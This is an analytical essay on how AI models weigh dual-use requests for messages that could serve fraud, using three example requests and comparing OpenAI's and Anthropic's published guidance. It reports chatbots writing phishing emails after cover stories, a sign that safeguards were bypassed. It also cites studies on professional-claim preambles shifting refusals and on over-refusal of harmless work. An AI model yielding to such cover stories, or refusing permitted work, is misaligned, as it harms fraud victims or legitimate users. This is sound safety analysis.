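# How language models should handle requests that could double as social engineering scripts

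## What these requests are and why their wording does not settle them

People often ask large language models to write ordinary correspondence, such as emails to colleagues, texts to relatives, and scripts for phone calls. Fraudsters need correspondence too, and the better a fraudulent message is, the more it resembles an ordinary one. Some requests would therefore suit an honest sender and a fraudster about equally well. These are called dual-use requests because the answer can serve a legitimate or a harmful end. The model has to respond even though the request doesn't show which of the two is asking, so helping may contribute to a theft, and refusing may turn away someone who had every right to ask.

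These frauds are forms of social engineering, which means deceiving people into handing over money, information or access instead of breaking into a system. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's public guide *Social engineering* ranks it among the most effective ways to compromise a system, often ahead of advanced technical attacks. Phishing is social engineering by an email, text or call that appears to come from a trusted sender. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to one target. In business email compromise, a fraudster diverts a company payment with a message that seems to come from an executive or a supplier. Despite the name, this fraud can also happen over phone calls and video meetings.

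Nearly all of these frauds depend on a pretext, the false identity and story that make a request seem normal. *Avoiding Social Engineering and Phishing Attacks*, from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, lists a new employee, a repair person and a researcher as typical identities, and warns that the attacker may even offer credentials.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints from the public to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, put reported losses for 2025 at $20.877 billion, up 26% from the year before. Online fraud accounted for about 85% of that, and phishing drew more complaints than any other type of crime. The total is only a rough guide to the problem here. It leaves out victims who never report, whose number is unknown, as CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* (2026) pointed out. It also covers much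 more than single deceptive messages. The largest share came from investment fraud, where the deception can go on for a long time and involve fake trading platforms.

### Three requests

Request A is for a text message telling a parent that the sender has a new phone number and asking for £800 for rent today. The user could be a student who has broken a phone in the week the rent is due, feels awkward about asking, and wants help with the tone. The user could also be a fraudster with a list of strangers' phone numbers. The student would simply be telling the parent about the new number, but the fraudster would use it as a pretext to explain why a son or daughter is writing from a number the parent has never seen. The FBI classes schemes like this as confidence fraud, in which the victim believes they are dealing with a relative, friend or partner.

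Request B is for a short email from a chief executive telling the accounts department to pay an attached invoice today. An executive might want it because a supplier is about to stop deliveries, or an assistant might be drafting it on the executive's behalf. A fraudster would want the same email to send with an invoice showing the fraudster's own bank details. An archived FBI page, *Business email compromise*, lists everyday requests that criminals have copied: a regular supplier sends an invoice with a new mailing address, a chief executive asks her assistant to buy gift cards as staff rewards, and a title company tells a homebuyer how to wire the down payment. The copies work because any of these requests could be genuine.

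Request C is for a phone dialogue in which a caller posing as IT support gets an employee to read out a login code, the one-time number a service sends to confirm a user's identity. An honest user might be a security trainer who wants staff to recognise such calls or a screenwriter writing a heist, while a fraudster would want a script to use on real calls.

The student and the executive in A and B mean their messages literally, whereas an honest user would want the dialogue in C only to depict a fraud, or to rehearse one with an organisation's permission. The deception in C is therefore plain to see, but you still can't tell from the text whether the user wants to teach the trick or perform it. Honest people often handle fraudulent text. OpenAI, for example, has reported seeing many people use its models to help them identify scams.

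The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security tells the public to watch for urgent language and for prompts to give up sensitive information, and all three requests contain one or the other. This is sound advice for somebody who has just received an unexpected message, but these signs are much weaker evidence about the person drafting one. Rent and invoices fall due on particular days, so a legitimate reminder can be urgent. A training dialogue without pressure would teach employees to expect a kind of call that they will never get.

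### What a fraud needs besides the text

A fraudster with a well-written message still needs a target, a channel to reach them, a believable identity and a way to collect the money.

The first three are harder to get for some schemes than for others. For request A, a list of phone numbers may be enough, since some of the people on it will have a grown-up child who rents. Request B takes more preparation, because the fraudster has to know who runs the company and who pays its bills, and has to send the email from an address that passes for the real one. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise Tactics Used to Facilitate the Acquisition of Commodities* describes criminals who impersonated real companies to order goods in bulk. Their orders, presumably worded like genuine ones, came from near-copies of the companies' email domains, with a letter missing or a word added, and used the names of current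 or former employees. The criminals also supplied fake credit references and fraudulent tax forms so that vendors would ship first and bill a month or two later.

Longer frauds need more supporting material. OpenAI described one network of scammers who ran fake dating profiles, posed as investment experts and law enforcement officers, and generated images of forged passports and legal notices. The company divides such scams into the "ping" (first contact), the "zing" (stirring up emotion) and the "sting" (taking the money). The first two stages rely largely on text, while the sting also requires somewhere for the victim to send the money.

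Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, argued that emptying a bank account with a stolen password is extremely hard, because the bank can reverse any transfer the customer denies making. Thieves therefore depend on mules, people who accept the reversible transfer into their own accounts and send the money on in a form that can't be reversed. A related paper, *Phishing and Money Mules*, concluded that the bottleneck in online fraud appears to be recruiting mules rather than stealing credentials.

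This argument applies only partly to requests A and B. It rests on US rules that reimburse customers whose passwords have been stolen, whereas a parent or an accounts clerk who falls for the message orders the payment personally. A persuasive message can therefore get the fraudster a payment that is harder for the victim to disown than one made with a stolen password. The fraudster may still not receive the money. Security Point Break (2026), a cybersecurity news site, reported from the FBI's figures that the bureau's recovery team froze $679 million of $1.16 billion in attempted theft in the cases it handled in 2025. Those cases are a small part of all reported losses, so the 58% success rate is a poor guide to the average victim's chances.

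Request C has a different gap, because a login code usually expires within minutes and is often useless by itself. So the caller typically needs the employee's password already, and must be trying to sign in while the employee is on the line.

A model that drafts the message supplies one part of all this. The request doesn't show whether the other parts exist unless the user mentions them.

### Where the deception sits

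The email in request B is an instruction if the chief executive sends it, but a crime if a stranger sends the same words from a look-alike address. The difference depends on who sends it, to whom, and whose bank account is on the invoice. The model has none of these facts unless the user supplies them, and it usually has no way to check them.

The law makes the same distinction. Under the UK's *Fraud Act 2006*, which covers England, Wales and Northern Ireland, an untrue or misleading statement counts as false only if the person making it knows that it is, or might be, untrue or misleading. To commit fraud, that person must also act dishonestly and intend to make a gain or cause a loss. Every element concerns the sender's situation and state of mind. Accordingly, the Home Office's explanatory notes to the Act identify the offence in phishing as the false claim that a legitimate financial institution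 sent the email.

The Act also covers preparation, which is closer to what a model does. It is an offence to possess, make or supply an "article" for use in fraud, and an article can be a computer file. One example in the Home Office notes is a file of draft letters for "advance fee" frauds, in which the victim pays up front for a benefit that never comes. But possessing the file is an offence only if the holder intends someone to use it for fraud, and making or supplying it is an offence only if the person has that intention or knows the file is designed for fraud. A trainer and a fraudster could therefore have the same draft, and only the fraudster would be breaking the law. The FBI similarly states in *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) that creating or distributing AI-generated material is "not inherently illegal", though criminals can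 use it to commit crimes.

In March 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor turned this observation into a general argument in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. "Phishing emails are just regular emails", they wrote. A typical one tells the recipient about an urgent project deadline and asks them to click a link or open an attachment. The malicious part is in the linked page or the attachment, and nobody shows that to the model. They concluded that the only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write any emails, and that the main defences should be email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses.

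OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam network that often targeted American men in their forties who worked in medicine. The network first contacted them by replying to their social media posts about golf. A filter that reads only the text could not identify a friendly remark about golf as part of a scam.

The conclusion, however, is too strong. Narayanan and Kapoor chose an email about a project deadline because it has almost no distinguishing features. Requests A, B and C are more specific. A new number, a sum of money and a deadline of today make a rarer combination than a deadline alone, and C describes a fraud outright. Such wording can change the odds that something is wrong, even when it can't settle the question. The AI Snake Oil essay also accepts that models should refuse to produce the few kinds of content that are harmful however they are used.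 A published reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues more moderately that some safeguards make sense inside the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. That seems right for dual-use messages, because their wording gives the model partial evidence.

### Requests that state the aim

Some requests state their purpose outright, as when a person asks for an email to trick pensioners out of their savings. In 2025 Reuters tested six popular chatbots on phishing emails aimed at older people. Five mostly refused when the request made the intent to defraud clear, but the sixth, xAI's Grok, wrote such an email when a reporter asked for one. Grok's safeguards failed on an easy case, which is a different problem from deciding how to handle an ambiguous request.

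OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), which announced the first draft of the company's written rules for its models, gives two examples about shoplifting. In one, a user asks for tips on getting away with it, and the ideal response is a refusal. In the other, a user who runs a small shop asks which shoplifting methods to look out for, and the ideal response is a list. An answer to the first request would contain much of the same information as that list.

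Some stated aims are more trustworthy than others, though. A model can generally believe a user who declares an intention to steal, because few people have a reason to pose as a fraudster. An innocent explanation is less reliable, since fraudsters have every reason to give one. Reuters found that all five of the chatbots that had mostly refused would write deceptive emails after mild persuasion or an innocent cover story. A fraudster can also give no purpose. The users behind requests A and B give none, and neither do most honest people who want a text message written.

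### Who is involved

The model's response affects four parties. The provider is the company that trains and serves the model. The operator is a business or developer that builds a product on the model and directs it through a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user doesn't normally see. The user types the request, and the recipient gets the finished message. If request B arrives through an invoicing app, the app's maker is the operator, the person drafting the email is the user and the accounts clerk is the recipient. When someone uses a provider's own chatbot, there may be no separate operator.

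Each party knows something different. The user knows what the message is for. The operator may know who its customers are. The provider can review all of an account's requests, which the AI Snake Oil essay considers a far easier way to spot misuse than judging one query at a time. The recipient may know that the rent was paid last week, or that the chief executive never emails the accounts department directly, and can also check. CISA advises people who doubt an email to contact the company through details they already have, and the FBI suggests that families agree on a secret word. But the recipient, who stands to lose the money, takes no part in the conversation with the model. The model has the request, the system prompt if there is one, and whatever the user has said so far.

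Providers have known about the problem for years. In March 2023, OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-4 technical report, which Reuters quotes, that the model was useful for drafting phishing emails. When the company announced its draft rules in May 2024, it used phishing to show how good intentions can conflict. OpenAI wrote that a security company may want artificial phishing emails to train classifiers that protect its customers by sorting fraudulent mail from genuine mail. The same ability is harmful when scammers use it.

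The security company needs convincing phishing emails because a classifier trained only on clumsy fakes is likely to miss the good ones. It probably also needs a lot of them. A scammer would ask for the same thing. Deliberately weak emails would not help the company or the scammer, and the announcement did not explain how a model should tell the two apart.

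## What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to do

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a long document describing how their models should behave, and each trains its models on its own document. Neither document has a rule about texts to parents or emails about invoices, so you have to work out what each one implies for requests A, B and C.

OpenAI's document is the Model Spec, whose first draft contained the shoplifting examples. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) has four rules that bear on dual-use messages. OpenAI has revised the Spec since then, most recently in October 2026, when it reorganised the text around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, 2026): faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026).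 The revision also added guidance on using past conversations, memories and other context to understand what a person intends. In his newsletter post *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new text similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice. The October 2025 rules are therefore probably still a fair guide to OpenAI's approach, though their wording may have changed.

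Anthropic's document for its models, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), mostly explains considerations for them to weigh, while OpenAI's mostly gives rules and worked examples. Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as the documents describe.

### OpenAI's four rules

OpenAI ranks instructions by authority. "Root" rules come first, and no operator or user can override them. They are followed by OpenAI's system messages, the operator's instructions, the user's instructions, and finally defaults that context alone can override. The four rules are all at root level, so an operator can use the system prompt to tell the model more about who is asking, but can't switch the rules off.

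The first rule is to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous. In OpenAI's example, a user types only "legal insider trading". The model should explain how company insiders may lawfully trade their own company's shares, rather than refuse because insider trading is a crime. Models should assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want.

Requests A and B can both be read as ordinary, and neither states a bad purpose, so the model should write the text to the parent and the email to accounts. It doesn't need to estimate how many fraudsters send such requests.

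That assumption ends when the user shows an illicit aim, and the second rule is that the model should then refuse. In OpenAI's example, a user who asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre should get the answer, because mentioning a bomb doesn't suggest a plan to build one. If the user wants the same figure in order to buy enough explosives, the model should refuse. The refusal withholds almost nothing, since anyone can look up the formula, but OpenAI reasons that helping a person who has announced an illicit aim would implicitly endorse it. The model also shouldn't refuse to help with a bomb and then supply the volume anyway.

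Request A would cross the same line if the user mentioned that the text was going to a list of strangers.

A legitimate goal doesn't excuse a dishonest method, either. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. The claim may be valid, but the model should decline to help with the signature and suggest an alternative, such as appealing the insurer's decision. The same reasoning would apply to an assistant who wanted to send request B's email in the name of a chief executive who knew nothing about it. Even if the company owed the supplier the money, the model should offer to draft an email in the assistant's own name.

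The third rule is never to ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse. When a user asks only for the volume of the bomb, OpenAI counts it as a violation to ask whether the user means to build one. Whether this rule is wise depends on what such questions achieve. The model can still ask the student when the rent is due, or the executive for the invoice number, because the answers would improve the message.

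Under the fourth rule, systems outside the model are mainly responsible for handling scamming and spamming. OpenAI explains that these violations are about how people use content after the model has generated it, which makes them hard to address through the model's behaviour. Narayanan and Kapoor made much the same argument about phishing emails. In its shoplifting example, OpenAI acknowledges that a thief could misuse the shopkeeper's list. It calls this "not ideal", treats it as misuse by a human and not as a fault in the model, and may act against the user's account. OpenAI forbids the model to act as an enforcer of the law, for example by reporting users on its own initiative.

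### Why request C is harder under the Spec

The Spec tells the model to presume good intentions, but only within its other limits. One limit forbids giving detailed, actionable steps for illicit activities, whatever the user's reason. If information has both harmful and legitimate uses, the model should keep to neutral facts and leave out step-by-step instructions and strategic insights that could increase the risk of harm.

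It's unclear whether a phone dialogue counts as a set of steps. In a short scene, a caller might claim to be from IT, mention a problem with the account and get the code. A fraudster would learn little from that scene that isn't in a public warning about such calls. A script with a prepared answer to every objection an employee might raise is much closer to instructions.

OpenAI has no example about pretexting, and its nearest examples suggest different answers. In one, a shopkeeper gets a list of shoplifting methods but no detailed instructions for using them. In another, a user who asks for a pamphlet recruiting young people to ISIS gets an outline of how such pamphlets work and of the warning signs that someone is a target. Following these examples, a model would explain the call to a security trainer but not write the dialogue. In the bomb example, however, a sinister word in the request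 isn't a reason to refuse, which suggests the model would write the scene for the trainer.

Under the Spec, a model should also default to inaction when two root rules conflict. A model that identified a conflict in request C would therefore refuse, even though the request contains no sign of bad intent. I expect models following the same text to respond differently to this request, depending on whether they identify a conflict.

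### Text that the user supplies

OpenAI has a separate rule for text that the user supplies. The model may translate, paraphrase, summarise, classify or format the text, or improve its grammar, even if it would have refused to write it from scratch. Someone who receives request A's text from an unknown number can ask the model to translate it or ask whether it looks like a scam. OpenAI argues that transforming material the user already has adds little risk, and that many simpler tools can do the same job.

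Under this exception, the output may contain only material drawn from the user's own text, so the model may not fill in missing parts, refine dangerous details or correct instructions meant for a crime. The exception lifts only the restrictions on certain kinds of content, so the rule against facilitating illicit behaviour still applies. That rule expressly covers improving a plan that the user provides.

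Suppose a user pastes in a draft of request C's dialogue, complains that two employees hung up on him, and asks for a better reply to use when the next one hesitates. The model should refuse, both because the reply would be new material and because the complaint shows that the calls are real. It should refuse even to proofread the draft, because the user has now revealed what it is for.

OpenAI's argument for the exception is weaker for fraud than for most subjects. A recipe for an illegal drug works just as well with spelling mistakes, but a fraudulent email may fail because of them. Translation can also let a fraudster target people whose language the fraudster doesn't speak. The point about simpler tools still partly holds, since translation software and grammar checkers existed long before chatbots.

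### How Anthropic weighs a harm

Anthropic relies less on rules. Askell and colleagues accept that clear rules are more predictable, make violations easier to identify and leave a model harder to manipulate. But situations often arise that the rules weren't written for, and training on a narrow rule can have broad effects. In their example, a model trained to always recommend professional help when a user discusses emotional topics might learn to put protecting itself above meeting the user's needs. Anthropic therefore keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions, which doesn't include ordinary fraud, and leaves most other decisions to the model's judgement.

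The constitution distinguishes a model's principals, who are the people it acts for, from others whose interests it should take into account. The operator and the user are principals. The parent in request A and the accounts clerk in request B are not, but the model should still weigh a loss to either of them. Refusing in order to protect them has its own risks. The constitution says that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'" and treats excessive caution as a risk just as real as harmfulness.

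When weighing a possible harm, Claude should consider how likely it is given the plausible reasons for the request, how severe and reversible it would be, and how many people it would affect. It should also consider uplift, meaning how much its help adds to what is freely available. Consent matters too, because a company that commissions a test of its own staff has agreed to the test, while a stranger's parent has not agreed to be targeted.

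Another factor is whether the model would cause the harm directly or contribute to harm that another person freely chooses to cause. Anthropic compares a locksmith who breaks into a house with one who taught a lockpicking class to a future burglar. The first is more culpable, though the teacher may also have done wrong. A model that drafts a text for a fraudster is more like the teacher.

### Imagining everyone who sends the request

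Claude usually can't verify who is asking, so Anthropic suggests that it imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message in the same context and look for the best response across all of them.

If 1,000 people send request A, some will be students and some may be fraudsters, but the model can't tell them apart because their words are identical. Its response is effectively a policy for all of them, not a judgement of any individual.

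Anthropic has Claude weigh a task's possible harm and benefits as well as the share of senders who are fraudsters. It considers some tasks so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a thousand, or one in a million, could use the answer to hurt people. Other tasks are acceptable even if most senders mean harm, because the damage would be small or the benefits large. A text about rent is far from the most dangerous tasks, since a fraudster could write one in a minute without help.

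A user's stated reason can affect how a model should respond, even though the model can't check it. If the user behind request C claims to run security training, an honest purpose becomes more likely, particularly if the operator's system prompt describes a training product. Anthropic also warns that people pose as professionals to get around a model's safeguards, so the model shouldn't grant every request that comes with such a claim. If the trainer turns out to be a fraudster, most people would put much of the blame on the fraudster for lying.

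An admission of bad intent counts for much more. In Anthropic's example, Claude should help a user who asks how to reset the password to an online bank account, but not if the user says the account is their grandmother's and they want to steal her money.

Anthropic also tells Claude that it is not the only safeguard against misuse, because Anthropic, operators and society at large have others. A model that acted as the last safeguard would have to refuse anything a fraudster could use, including requests A and B. But the other safeguards protect some recipients better than others. A large company may require a second person to approve every payment, while a parent who gets an urgent text may have only their own suspicion.

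These considerations favour writing the messages in A and B. A fraudulent invoice could cost far more than £800, but the email is only a small part of that fraud. The answer to request C depends more on its details. Anthropic says the failings of an overcautious model include assuming bad intent on thin evidence and refusing to engage with fiction, which favours helping the screenwriter. The case for helping is weaker if the user wants the dialogue to name a real company and its actual IT staff.

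### Why the honesty rules don't settle it

Anthropic holds Claude to a standard of honesty that rules out even white lies, but the standard applies only to sincere assertions, meaning statements that Claude itself puts forward as true. It doesn't cover persuasive essays or role-play that the user has set up, so Claude could write the caller's lies in request C without violating it.

When Claude drafts a text to a parent about a new phone number, it isn't telling the user that anybody has a new number. The user already knows whether that is true, and if the text deceives the parent, the user is the one deceiving them. The honesty rules therefore neither forbid nor approve the draft, and the decision falls under harm avoidance.

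A broader rule would be unworkable. A model that had to guarantee the truth of every sentence it drafted couldn't write a villain's dialogue. It also couldn't write request B's email, because it has no information about whether the company owes the money.

The position changes when a model contacts the recipient itself. An AI agent that phoned an employee and claimed to work in IT would itself be lying. OpenAI also treats actions more strictly than drafts. It forbids an agent to engage in deception and other high-risk activities unless its instructions explicitly authorise them, and it counts sending an email as a side effect that the agent must control.

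### What the usage policies add

Usage policies address customers rather than models and are blunter about fraud. OpenAI's policies prohibit scams and spam. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2025) bans generating content for scams and phishing.

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans fraud, scams and phishing but allows exceptions for educational and artistic purposes, which could cover the trainer and the screenwriter in request C. Meta's *Llama 3.1 Acceptable Use Policy* (2024) bans impersonating another person without consent, authorisation or legal right, so an assistant who drafts request B's email with the chief executive's permission would not break this rule.

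All of these bans depend on what the customer does with the text. They give a provider grounds to close a fraudster's account once it has found one, but they don't help a model that has only request A to judge from. OpenAI uses automated monitoring to look for violations. After human review, it may refer cases to law enforcement if they involve an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe risk to public safety, but a single £800 fraud would presumably not qualify.

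### Where the two approaches part, and what critics object to

Both companies want their models to write the messages in A and B, and to refuse if the user says they are for fraud. The companies differ more when a request is suspicious but the user hasn't said it is for fraud.

Suppose the user behind request B wants the same email in the names of five chief executives at five unrelated companies. Under Anthropic's exercise, a few of the imagined people sending this request might be freelance assistants with several clients, but fraudsters would make up a much larger share than before, and Claude could reasonably stop helping. Under OpenAI's rules, the response depends on whether the request indicates illicit intent or leaves it unclear.

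OpenAI sometimes expects its models to infer what a user hasn't said. In one example, a user who has lost a job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy a rope, and the model should respond to the risk of suicide, which the user never mentions. A model could draw a similar inference about the five executives. But the instruction to assume the best discourages that inference, and the Spec doesn't state how strong the evidence of fraud has to be.

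Claude may also ask what an ambiguous request is for, since Anthropic has no counterpart to OpenAI's third rule. For request C, it could ask who will use the dialogue and let the answer affect how much it writes.

One objection to OpenAI's rules is that users benefit from hiding a harmful purpose. The two bomb examples show users which clause to leave out, and a fraudster who states no purpose gets the messages in A and B without being questioned. This is a real weakness, but any policy that helps students without requiring an explanation will also help fraudsters who don't give one.

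Mowshowitz instead criticises the examples that OpenAI added in October 2026. He argues that in many of them several reasons point to the same answer, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The same is true of some older examples. Refusing a person who is shopping for explosives takes little judgement, whereas an example about a pretexting call would have settled much of the uncertainty over request C.

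Anthropic's approach is harder to check from outside. Anyone reading a conversation can see whether a model asked a forbidden question, but it is much harder to tell whether the model considered the right range of possible senders, especially when nobody outside the company knows who sends such requests. Askell and colleagues concede that relying on judgement makes a model's behaviour somewhat less predictable, less transparent and harder to evaluate.

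They also name conditions under which firm rules work better, including when the lack of a firm commitment would give people an incentive to manipulate the model. Fraud seems to meet that condition, as the cover stories in Reuters' test showed, but a rule that would help is hard to find. A ban on urgent requests for money would turn away the student and the executive. Both companies already ban assisting declared fraud, but that doesn't stop a fraudster with a cover story.

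## Judging intent from the request and its context

A fraudster who lies about their purpose still has to tell the model what the message should contain, and some contents are far more common in fraud than in honest correspondence. A model can use these contents as evidence for intent inference, which is estimating from a request and its context what the user plans to do with the answer.

A feature of a request is evidence of fraud only if fraudsters' requests have it more often than honest ones do. Most published figures cover only the fraudulent side. *Persuasion and Phishing* (2024) reports authority cues, such as the names of known organisations or orders in the imperative, in 116 of 200 phishing emails. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content*, classified 2.9 million phishing emails and found that 63.5% posed as a company and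 4.1% as a government body. Neither study counted the same features in honest email, where real companies also write in their own names, so a feature common in phishing may still be poor evidence of fraud. Both studies also describe emails that people received, which may differ from the requests that people type into a model.

### Cues that honest messages share

Urgency, money, emotion and authority are weak cues to a requester's intent. Avon and Somerset Police, a British force, put authority, urgency and emotion on a checklist for people who receive suspicious messages. These cues and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's warning signs are much weaker evidence about the person drafting a message. For example, an order to pay, as in request B, has to come from somebody with the authority to give it.

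Researchers who build phishing tests can easily find legitimate emails with the same features as phishing emails. *Alexa, What's a Phishing Email?* covers fourteen principles of persuasion or combinations of them, such as authority with scarcity, and includes one phishing email and one legitimate email for each. *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026) contains 146 invented workplace emails, with links, attachments and generic greetings in both classes. Urgent language is more common in the phishing emails, but the researchers used these cues when they constructed the set, so the difference partly reflects their expectations.

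Plausible detail is also weak evidence of honesty. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) had 180 American workers rate AI-written phishing emails at four levels of personal detail, from the name of the workplace up to a coworker and a shared project. Each added level made the emails 2.4 points more convincing on a 100-point scale. A user who mentions the landlord's name and the exact rent seems more like a real student, but someone preparing a spear phishing message would supply the same kind of detail.

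### Cues that honest senders rarely need

Most strong cues are features that help a fraud work but that an honest message doesn't need, such as a request for secrecy. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Examples of Family Emergency Scams* describes callers who ask the victim to keep quiet because another relative might recognise the scam. A student asking a parent for rent money may be embarrassed, but usually has no reason to stop that parent from talking to the other.

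| What the user asks for | Why a fraudster wants it | When an honest user might |
|---|---|---|
| A message in the name of a specific third party | The recipient trusts that person or organisation | An assistant drafts with the executive's permission |
| An instruction to keep the matter secret or skip the usual checks | A second person might stop the payment | A surprise party, or a confidential takeover |
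| A request for a login code or password | It opens the recipient's account | A training exercise or a film script |
| One message for many people the user doesn't know | Only a few will fall for it | A charity appeal or an advertisement |
| Wording that gets past spam or fraud filters | The filters would block the message | A newsletter keeps landing in spam folders |

Each of these cues has innocent uses, so its strength depends on the rest of the request. A long list of recipients is normal for a charity appeal but close to conclusive for request A, because a student has only a parent or two to ask for rent. For request C, the login code is weaker evidence than the table suggests, because any realistic dialogue about this fraud has to include one.

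Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested whether software can detect such cues when the rest of a message hardly changes. He took harmful messages and made harmless versions that kept the opening, the sender and most of the words, but dropped the pressure, the secrecy and the requests for money, codes or account access. Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for fraud and abuse, classified both messages correctly in 139 of 149 pairs. An IT company commissioned the study. Every message in it is synthetic, so real messages may be harder to classify.

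### How far a cue should move the estimate

Even a strong cue may leave fraud unlikely, because the estimate has to start from the base rate, the share of people sending a given request who intend fraud. Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that the base rate is 1 in 1,000, and that 40% of fraudulent requests but only 1% of honest ones include an instruction to keep the matter secret.

Out of 100,000 such requests, 100 come from fraudsters and 99,900 from honest users. The secrecy instruction appears in 40 of the fraudulent requests and 999 of the honest ones. So about 4% of the 1,039 requests with the instruction are fraudulent. That is almost forty times the rate among all requests, but the other 96% still come from honest users.

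Bayes' rule gives the same result in one step:

odds of fraud after the cue = odds before the cue × (frequency in fraud ÷ frequency in honest requests)

Here the odds of fraud are 1 to 999 before the cue, and multiplying by the ratio of 40 makes them 40 to 999 afterwards. If urgency appeared in 80% of fraudulent requests and 40% of honest ones, its ratio would be 2, and an urgent request would have about a 0.2% chance of being fraudulent.

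Now suppose the request also has a second cue that is independent of secrecy and 50 times more common in fraud. The odds of fraud become 2,000 to 999, a probability of about 67%, so two strong cues have made a remote possibility the more likely explanation.

Tuzhykov's results show how the base rate affects a real detector. On English text, the social engineering part of Tuteliq Detect flagged 92.5% of harmful messages and 4.3% of harmless ones. About half of the test messages were harmful, so 95.7% of its flags were correct. If only 1% of messages were harmful, as might be true on a real platform, the same rates would make only about 18% of its flags correct. Tuzhykov's cautious estimate, which allows for the small sample, is 8.3%. A model that refused whenever a message looked like social engineering could likewise find that most of the messages it refused were harmless.

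### Cues that come as a set

The 67% holds only if the two cues are independent, and cues in a fraud rarely are. The scammers described by the FTC ask for secrecy, stress urgency and play on the victim's emotions in a single call. Park and colleagues found that the story in a phishing email largely determines what the sender asks for. Senders told the recipient to phone or use a messaging service in 59% of the invoice emails, asked for a reply in 60% of those posing as internal business, and demanded cryptocurrency in 51% of the extortion emails.

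Suppose the second cue is an instruction not to call the sender, and it appears in 50% of fraudulent requests and 1% of honest ones, which gives the ratio of 50 used above. But somebody planning a surprise party may want both secrecy and no phone calls. Among requests that already ask for secrecy, the instruction not to call might appear in 80% of the fraudulent ones and 20% of the honest ones. The ratio is then only 4, and the probability of fraud is about 14% instead of 67%.

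Counting related cues separately usually overstates the evidence of fraud, because a strong cue is rare among honest users. If half of all fraudsters use an instruction but only 1% of honest users need it, the instruction can be at most twice as common among fraudsters who also show a related cue, but it could be twenty times as common among honest users with an unusual reason for writing. A model should therefore treat several cues from the same story as little more than one cue.

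### What a typed purpose is worth

The same calculation applies to a stated purpose or profession. Suppose that, among people who send request C, 30% of the honest ones and 10% of the fraudsters say they run security training. The claim then cuts the odds of fraud to a third of what they were. But the more reliably a claim gets people what they want, the weaker it becomes as evidence, because fraudsters learn to make it. If 30% of the fraudsters made this one, it would no longer change the odds.

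What users say about themselves can still be useful because the model can compare it with the rest of the conversation. For example, a self-described screenwriter becomes harder to believe after asking for the dialogue to be adapted to one bank's current login procedure.

Experiments suggest that models don't handle such claims consistently. In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) gave five models 50 tasks that involved finding, demonstrating or exploiting software flaws. They then repeated the tasks with an opening sentence in which the user claimed to be doing a lab assignment, working on a security team, testing a client's defences or benchmarking AI models. Three of the models hardly changed. Claude Opus 5.5 refused every risky request with or without the added sentence, but the share of safe requests it helped with fell from 53.4% to between 37.0% and 50.7%, depending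 on the claim. GPT-5.6 Terra's refusals of risky requests fell from 54.5% to between 20.8% and 50.6%. The lab assignment had the largest effect on both models.

These were hacking tasks, and in the study's main runs the providers' content filters accounted for 99.5% of closed models' refusals. The figures may therefore reflect the filters more than the models' own judgement.

Professional claims can also make models more likely to refuse. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports this effect in four small open-weight models when an unverifiable claim of authority was added to harmless prompts. Models may associate such claims with misuse because people trying to get around safeguards have made them so often, but the study does not establish the cause.

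Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, found that three frontier models refused a request with one preamble but carried out the same actions with another. They conclude that stated intent is unreliable and propose judging a request by its content instead. But their criteria include how often legitimate users make such a request, and they accept that rarity may suggest malice.

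### What the operator and earlier messages add

The operator's system prompt can change the base rate before the model considers any cue. If request C arrives through a training product that accepts only companies it has checked, nearly everyone sending it will be a trainer. In the secrecy example, a base rate of 1 in 10,000 would lower the probability of fraud from 4% to 0.4%, while a base rate of 1 in 100 would raise it to 29%. A system prompt can also raise the base rate, for instance if it describes a tool for texting purchased lists of phone numbers and the user sends request A.

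A system prompt is better evidence of intent than a user's own claim when the user is on somebody else's product and can't write the prompt. But the operator who writes it may be a fraudster. Anyone who can buy access to a model can describe an imaginary training company, so the description is only as trustworthy as the provider's checks on its customers. CyberDualEval doesn't address this problem, because Saebo and colleagues put their sentences in the user's part of the prompt.

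Earlier messages can also change the estimate a lot. A user who has spent half an hour asking about a landlord and a cracked screen is probably the student. A fraudster could invent that history, but has little reason to when the request works without it. If the user has instead been asking how to receive money without giving a real name, request A is more likely to come from a fraudster.

In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) measured how models respond when users explain why they are asking. They took 398 queries that sound harmful, gave each an innocent purpose, and listed the pieces of information a user with that purpose would need. The 14 models supplied 10.5% to 37.6% of these items when given the query alone, and 25.1% to 72.1% when the purpose was included. In longer conversations, users who explained their purpose got 37.0% to 75.2% of what they needed, while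 those who only objected, reworded the query or made small talk got 15.3% to 49.6%.

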